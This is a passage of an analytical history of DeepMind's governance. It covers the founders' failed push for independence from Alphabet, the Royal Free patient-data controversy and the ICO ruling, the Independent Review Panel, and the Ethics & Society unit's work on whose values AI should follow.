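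By 2022, according to DeepMind, the company's workforce was "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies". The following year's accounts listed the business risk that those companies might fail to attract and retain talent. If DeepMind Technologies had broken away then, it would have had to persuade its researchers to change employers.

A breakaway lab would also have needed new computers. Access to Google's computing power had been a main attraction of the sale, and a lab that trained programs on millions of games or trillions of words could not easily do without it. Who owned the intellectual property is less certain. A company that does research for a paying customer usually hands over the results, so Google had a strong claim to most of what DeepMind produced. The Review Agreement reportedly made an exception for AGI, but DeepMind had not built AGI, so a breakaway lab would have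 needed Google's permission to keep using much of its own work.

The founders' best leverage was that people could resign. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and that Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. But leaving could be expensive, because the founders and early employees had to wait for part of their payout from the sale. A source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back the founders' payout date by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth about £100m. Hodson thought he was unlikely to leave anyway, because he cared about money mainly as a way to do his work, which Google was paying for.

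Formal control lay with Alphabet too. Companies House's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, an entry in the British company register, shows that DeepMind Holdings has held at least 75 per cent of the votes and the right to appoint and remove directors since November 2019. *DeepMind Holdings Limited*, the register's entry for the parent, lists as its three officers a firm acting as secretary, a regional controller with a Dublin address, and Kenneth Yi, who was also a director of DeepMind Technologies. None of the founders was a director of either company in 2022. People chosen by the group would therefore have decided whether DeepMind ever took Google to court. Yi and his colleagues did not necessarily run the research, since large groups often appoint administrators to the boards of their subsidiaries.

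These records are later than the 2018 term sheet, so they cannot establish who held each contract during the founders' negotiations. They do suggest that the negotiations failed because the founders needed Alphabet's agreement for every important part of their plan, and Alphabet could keep everything it had by doing nothing.

### The case for Google's refusal

Google had good reasons to refuse. It had bought the whole company and covered years of losses, and it told DeepMind that a non-profit structure made no sense after so much investment. Alphabet's directors also had to answer to its shareholders, and would have struggled to justify giving up a leading AI laboratory while promising it billions of dollars.

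Pichai's objection was stronger still. Google used AI in search, advertising and translation, and expected to use much more of it. If DeepMind had become independent, some of Google's most important technology would have come from a supplier it could not direct. A licence might have solved this for ordinary products, but the founders wanted a board that could refuse to hand over a system it considered dangerous, and a licence that guaranteed Google access would have removed that power. Google therefore had more reason to reject the board's veto, the plan's most important safety measure, than any other part of the plan.

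The founders' claim to this power was also open to question, since no voters or regulators had chosen them and they had their own ambitions to protect. The 3-3-3 board partly addressed this by giving three votes to independents, though its value would have depended on who picked them. The charter of a global interest company would have raised a similar question, since somebody would have had to enforce it against the people running the company.

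DeepMind worried that a company with shareholders and competitors, even one whose managers were as honest as its own, would find it hardest to slow down when caution would most hurt its business. Events in 2022 gave this concern some support. DeepMind was still holding back Sparrow when OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Google hurried to respond. But an independent DeepMind would have faced the same competition with less money. OpenAI began as a non-profit and still took billions from Microsoft to pay for computing, so a different legal structure would probably not have spared DeepMind the pressure to release products.

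### Hassabis's verdict on governance

Hassabis later told Mallaby that "Safety isn't about governance structures," although he had spent years trying to build one. He said this after he had lost the argument with Google, and for a book that he helped with. Still, there is some evidence for his view. A board cannot make a system safe if nobody knows how, and the safety board's first meeting achieved nothing. Legg and his colleagues, meanwhile, produced their work on learning from human feedback without needing any change in who owned the lab.

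In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the formal authority that DeepMind's founders had wanted for theirs, but it could not overrule the staff and investors on whom the company depended.

The same evidence fits the opposite reading, that only law made outside the company could have bound its owner. Every safeguard at DeepMind depended on Google's consent to sign it, fund it or leave it in place. A law would have applied without that consent, and it could also have covered Google Brain and OpenAI, so that a cautious lab would not fall behind its rivals. On this view, the founders' structures failed because they were private arrangements with a much stronger party, and their failure shows little about governance in general.

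The second reading is more convincing, although "only" goes too far. A contract can bind an owner if independent people have the right to enforce it, and the founders were in the best position to demand such a contract before they sold, when Facebook and Musk were also interested in the company. They used that position to get a board whose main reported power would begin at an unknown date. Outside law was also limited, because no government had rules for AGI in 2014 and few officials would have known what such rules should require.

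Hassabis has since moved some way towards outside oversight, calling in July 2026 for an AI standards body. This fits his verdict if he meant only that structures inside a company do not make its AI safe. A standards body would still need legal powers to stop a company that disagreed with it. Without them, it would depend on the consent of the large laboratories, as the Ethics Board had depended on Google's.

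### The merger and later control of the lab

Google announced in April 2023 that it would combine DeepMind with Google Brain. It was under pressure from ChatGPT, and its two expensive groups were developing separate language models and competing for the same computing power. Pichai said a single team would make faster progress. Hassabis became chief executive of the new Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist.

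The merger was in some ways a victory for Hassabis, who now ran both laboratories, including the one that the original agreement had reportedly left out. But he had gained this authority as a Google executive responsible for its main AI models, and the lab's work was now much closer to Google's products. The company's stated mission changed from "to solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity" in the 2022 accounts to building AI responsibly "to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives" in DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024). The directors described the merger as an "internal alignment of priorities" with no effect on the company's operations that year. That may be legally accurate, since DeepMind Technologies was already selling all its research to the group.

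The promise about weapons later weakened. In 2018 Google published its own pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new policy. By 2026 the lab was in a "very public fight" with its staff over defence contracts, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

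In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit as a senior vice president under Pichai, without the title of chief executive, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Hassabis told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to help influence what came next, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers feared the "firewall" between the lab and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said the lab would keep its research autonomy.

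Dean left Google at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, which can legally pursue a public purpose alongside profit. He told the *New York Times* that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. Alphabet agreed to invest in it and supply its computing power.

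## Royal Free patient records, the outside reviewers and the Ethics and Society unit

DeepMind's founders designed the Ethics Board for a technology that did not yet exist, but the lab's work with hospitals raised more immediate questions because, from late 2015, it held medical records on about 1.6 million people. DeepMind invited outsiders to review this work, and in 2017 it set up a unit to study the wider ethics of AI. Neither group had any publicly stated power to stop a project.

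### The records and the app

On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, signed an Information Sharing Agreement with Google UK Limited. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, DeepMind was to process about 1.6 million partial records under the agreement. The records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. The transfer began that November.

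The hospital wanted the records for Streams, a phone app that alerted staff to signs of acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function that doctors often notice late. Royal Free's *Request for information* (2016), a letter defending the project, lists personal details, test results, and codes for diagnoses and procedures. The results included blood tests ordered by family doctors.

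Streams generated its alerts with a formula that NHS England had introduced in 2014, not with machine learning. The formula is based on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. It divides a patient's new creatinine result by a baseline, usually the median of the past year's results or the lowest from the past week. A ratio of 1.5 or more triggers an alert. With a baseline of 80, a result of 130 gives a ratio of about 1.6 and the lowest of three alert levels, while a result of 240 gives the highest. Streams sent the alert to a clinician's phone along with the patient's history.

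The formula needed one year of one kind of blood test, and the hospital had supplied five years of many kinds of data. The Royal Free replied that doctors treating AKI also want to know about earlier kidney injuries, kidney stones or a transplant. It said it could not predict which patients would arrive next, and that a gap in someone's history might lead to avoidable harm. It also said clinicians would read the old records in the app and nobody was using them to train algorithms. The hospital and DeepMind hoped to develop AI tools later. They had applied in November 2015 for approval to do research on anonymised or pseudonymised data, but that work had not started by July 2016.

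This is a good argument for giving a finished app a full set of records, but Streams was still a prototype. The hospital tested it on only 13 days between December 2015 and May 2016, and it did not go into regular use until early 2017. DeepMind therefore held the records for over a year before any patient's care depended on them.

### Was testing "direct care"?

British hospitals rely on implied consent when a doctor passes a patient's notes to a specialist, rather than asking permission each time. They assume that someone who accepts treatment expects the people providing it to see the relevant records. Implied consent applies only to direct care, meaning the care of that particular patient. The Royal Free argued that Streams was a tool for direct care and that implied consent therefore covered the transfer.

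Hal Hodson, then a reporter at *New Scientist*, revealed the agreement and the scale of the transfer in April 2016. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017) points out that most of the 1.6 million patients had never had AKI. The campaign group medConfidential complained to the authorities in June 2016.

Hodson and the legal scholar Julia Powles then examined the deal in a 2017 paper in the journal *Health and Technology*. They argued that direct care could not cover people who were not being tested or treated for kidney injury, and they doubted that DeepMind was merely following the hospital's instructions. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper, *DeepMind-Royal Free deal is 'cautionary tale' for health care* (2017), Powles said public institutions should be subject to stronger regulation before giving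 away such sensitive data.

DeepMind and the hospital replied that the paper contained serious errors and misrepresented ordinary NHS practice. Hospitals already paid outside companies to run systems that held every patient's records, including those of patients who would never need a particular feature. That is a fair answer to the complaint about patients without kidney trouble, at least for a system that doctors are using, but it does not settle whether a hospital can rely on implied consent while still testing a system.

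Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, thought it could not. She advised the government on the use of patient data but had no statutory powers at the time. In October 2016 she told the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, in a letter that clinicians had not yet used Streams to care for anyone. The letter, *The Royal Free Hospital’s sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), also criticises the hospital for telling patients too little, giving them no real chance to object and failing to assess the privacy risks at the start. The published contract did not mention the blood tests from family doctors. Caldicott proposed asking the hospital to consider taking the data back.

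That December, Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, told the hospital in her letter *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. The hospital answered six days later that it had used identifiable data only to test Streams, never to develop it. Caldicott considered this reply and reached the same conclusion in February 2017. IT Pro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS* quotes her view that the purpose of the transfer was testing, "and not for the provision of direct care to patients."

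By then the disagreement was fairly narrow. The Royal Free said no responsible hospital would deploy a system it had not tested on real data, and Caldicott accepted that such testing was important. But the hospital still needed a legal basis for the tests, and a reason why a few days of them required so many people's records.

### The Commissioner's ruling

The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. Her office's announcement, *Royal Free* (2017), states that patients "would not have reasonably expected" the hospital to use their information in this way. She found that the hospital had breached four of the Act's eight principles. It had not processed the data fairly and lawfully, had shared more than it needed to, had not respected patients' rights over their data, and had not put adequate contractual controls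 on DeepMind.

Denham told the hospital to:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials;
- set out how it would keep its duty of confidence to patients;
- complete a privacy impact assessment;
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with her.

She did not impose a fine, although the law allowed one of up to £500,000. The hospital could keep using the data in Streams while it made the changes, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*.

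The ruling was against the hospital because it was the data controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used. Denham classed DeepMind as a data processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Caldicott had been less sure, because parts of the contract read like an agreement between two controllers. The distinction settled who was legally responsible, but the hospital wrote in its letter that it had drafted the contract with DeepMind. DeepMind therefore shared some practical responsibility for the contract's failings.

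DeepMind accepted part of the blame in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*. It admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, and had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians without making itself accountable to patients. "We got that wrong," it wrote. DeepMind and the hospital had already replaced their contract with a more detailed one in November 2016, and DeepMind published its later NHS contracts.

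The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the hospital's current use of Streams was lawful, but the argument about confidentiality continued. In *Common law duty of confidentiality* (Denham, 2018), the Commissioner asked for Caldicott's views on the audit's approach, which she understood gave Caldicott "some cause for concern". Denham added that she knew of no guidance specifically on how health organisations could avoid breaching confidence when they introduced technology like Streams. The Royal Free had some excuse for finding the law unclear, but that does not explain why it told patients so little.

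### What Streams did for patients

Connell, Montgomery and colleagues published the main evaluation in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2019. DeepMind paid some of them as advisers. They studied emergency patients who already had AKI on arrival, before and after the Royal Free introduced Streams together with a specialist response team and a treatment protocol. They compared the Royal Free with another hospital that had not made these changes.

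The main measure was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 20 per cent of its baseline by discharge. The researchers found no immediate improvement in this, or in 30-day survival, the need for dialysis or the length of stay. Recovery rates rose gradually at the Royal Free, but the difference in trend from the comparison hospital was not statistically significant.

Staff recognised AKI sooner, and the share of emergency cases they missed fell from 12.4 to 3.3 per cent. A companion study estimated that the cost of treating each patient fell by about £2,100, not counting the technology. Because the app, the team and the protocol arrived together, neither study could show how much of the benefit came from Streams. The best evidence is that Streams helped staff do their jobs but did not measurably help patients recover, though an improvement in survival might have been too small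 for a study of one hospital to detect.

### The patients' claim

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of everyone whose records the companies had received. He used a representative action, which lets one person sue for a group without each member joining, provided they all have the "same interest" in the claim.

His claim failed because of this condition. To treat 1.6 million people as having the same claim, his lawyers had to leave out anything that applied only to some of them, such as a sensitive diagnosis or distress at the news. The court therefore had to ask whether the least affected member of the group could win. That person might have visited once about a minor problem, had little in their record and not been upset. In May 2023 the High Court decided that such a person had no realistic prospect of proving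 a reasonable expectation of privacy or more than trivial harm, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024.

The courts did not rule that the transfer had been lawful. A patient whose records revealed something intimate might have had a better case suing alone, but few people would pay for a lawsuit against Google over a modest sum. In practice, the Commissioner's ruling against the hospital was the only legal sanction imposed for the transfer.

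### The Independent Review Panel

DeepMind had meanwhile appointed nine unpaid outsiders to an Independent Review Panel, chaired by Julian Huppert, a former Member of Parliament. DeepMind later said it had invited them long before any media criticism, though Huppert wrote in a July 2016 email, more than two months after the *New Scientist* story, that they had "recently been asked to serve". In the same email, enclosed with a letter from Caldicott (2016), he wrote that part of their job was to confirm that DeepMind Health met the highest ethical and regulatory standards in its use of patient data.

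The members could question staff, read contracts, commission outside experts and publish what they found, but they could not block a contract or order DeepMind to delete data.

The panel published its first report two days after the Commissioner's ruling. It criticised the original agreement as unclear and DeepMind for engaging the public too late. Its security experts found only minor weaknesses in DeepMind's systems. The panel also described how poor the alternatives in the NHS could be, with some doctors sending each other scans over Snapchat.

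The second report, in June 2018, focused more on DeepMind's business. The panel wanted to know how the company would make money from health care, how it would work with Alphabet and what data it could ever transfer there. It also warned that DeepMind might gain too much market power if hospitals came to depend on its systems. Science|Business' *Google’s DeepMind Health told to explain how it will make money* quotes the panel describing the question about money as one "many feel foolish for not previously asking of the tech giants".

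One member, Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service, had already resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. They said that when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert argued that the panel was "more radical" than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

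Each had a point, because a non-executive director can vote on a company's decisions but usually has to keep its secrets, while the panel could publish its criticisms but had no vote. Public criticism can work well on a company that needs hospitals to trust it, but it works less well once the company has decided to accept the damage to its reputation, when a vote would be more useful.

Mallaby's book makes the opposite complaint, shared by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, that outsiders who join such a body criticise the company to prove their independence. Reviewers do have that incentive, since one who approves of everything looks like a company spokesman. But the panel gave reasons that anyone could check. In June 2018 it asked about DeepMind's relationship with Alphabet, a question that proved important five months later, when Alphabet reorganised its health work. The panel had also reported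 favourably on DeepMind's security, which is hard to explain if its members were mainly trying to look tough.

### The move to Google Health

On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health. Hodson reports that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and critics, including Powles, accused the company of breaking its word.

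DeepMind answered that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. It added that Google could not use the data for its other products just because Streams had become a Google service. This reply addressed the fear that Google might combine medical records with search histories or use them to sell advertising, and no public evidence shows that Google did either. But Suleyman had promised that patient data would not be associated with any Google service. Using the data in Streams broke that promise as written once Streams became a Google service.

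The hospitals' legal position was stronger than the promise because, as data controllers, they could decide whether Google took over their contracts. Patients did not have this choice. Most of the hospitals agreed in 2019, including the Royal Free, but Yeovil District Hospital did not.

The panel closed with the move, just as the relationship with Google that it had asked about was becoming much closer. DeepMind said it had created the panel for a British company and that the structure was unlikely to be right for a global effort. Google announced in 2021 that it would discontinue Streams.

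### Ethics and Society

DeepMind launched its Ethics & Society unit in October 2017, three months after the Commissioner's ruling. Verity Harding, who had worked on policy at Google, and Sean Legassick, a technologist, led it. They wanted to help engineers put ethics into practice and help society anticipate the effects of AI. The unit committed to research that was socially beneficial, rigorous, open, interdisciplinary and inclusive. It also promised not to influence the results of studies it paid for, and to disclose any funding it gave outside collaborators.

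Six unpaid outside fellows advised on the research. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence; the economist Diane Coyle; Christiana Figueres, who had led the United Nations' work on climate change; and James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey.

The political philosopher Iason Gabriel examined whose values an AI system should follow, a question Leike and his colleagues had left aside in their safety research. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he compared several things a system might be built to follow. Following instructions literally can produce results nobody wanted. Following a person's preferences is better, but people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others. Serving the user's interests avoids some of the harm to the user, but what is good for one person may still be unfair to others. Gabriel therefore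 favoured principles that take other people's claims into account.

Because people disagree deeply about morality, he thought designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than look for the one true theory and impose it. One option is to start from what many cultures already endorse, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows what position they will hold in society. A third is to combine people's actual views through voting or public discussion. But human rights leave many hard cases open, philosophers disagree about what people would choose behind the veil, and a majority can vote to mistreat a minority.

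Gabriel and his colleagues later tested the veil in an online game, in five studies with 2,508 participants. Players in groups of four harvested trees, and some had much poorer fields than others. They chose between an AI assistant that raised the group's total harvest and one that helped the worst-off player. Players who did not know which field they would get were more likely to help the worst-off than players who knew. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) shows that the thought experiment can change real choices, though a game with small stakes and two options is very different from choosing rules for an AI used by millions of people.

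DeepMind's ethics researchers also influenced its products through advice. In 2021 they published a list of 21 risks from language models, including discrimination, false information and leaks of private data, and Sparrow's designers drew on this work when they wrote the chatbot's rules. DeepMind did not publicly give the unit authority to stop or change a project, and the unit's fellows advised on research but did not approve products. A separate internal committee, which included ethicists but answered to the lab, reviewed projects and papers.

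The unit's name gradually fell out of use, and its researchers continued in other teams. Gabriel stayed at the lab and in 2024 led a long study of the ethics of AI assistants. In September 2026 Manyika, by then a senior Google executive, became a director of the new DeepMind Institute with Legg and Hassabis (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Like the earlier unit, the institute brings in outside thinkers and publishes ideas about AI's effects on society, and it has no stated power over what Google builds.
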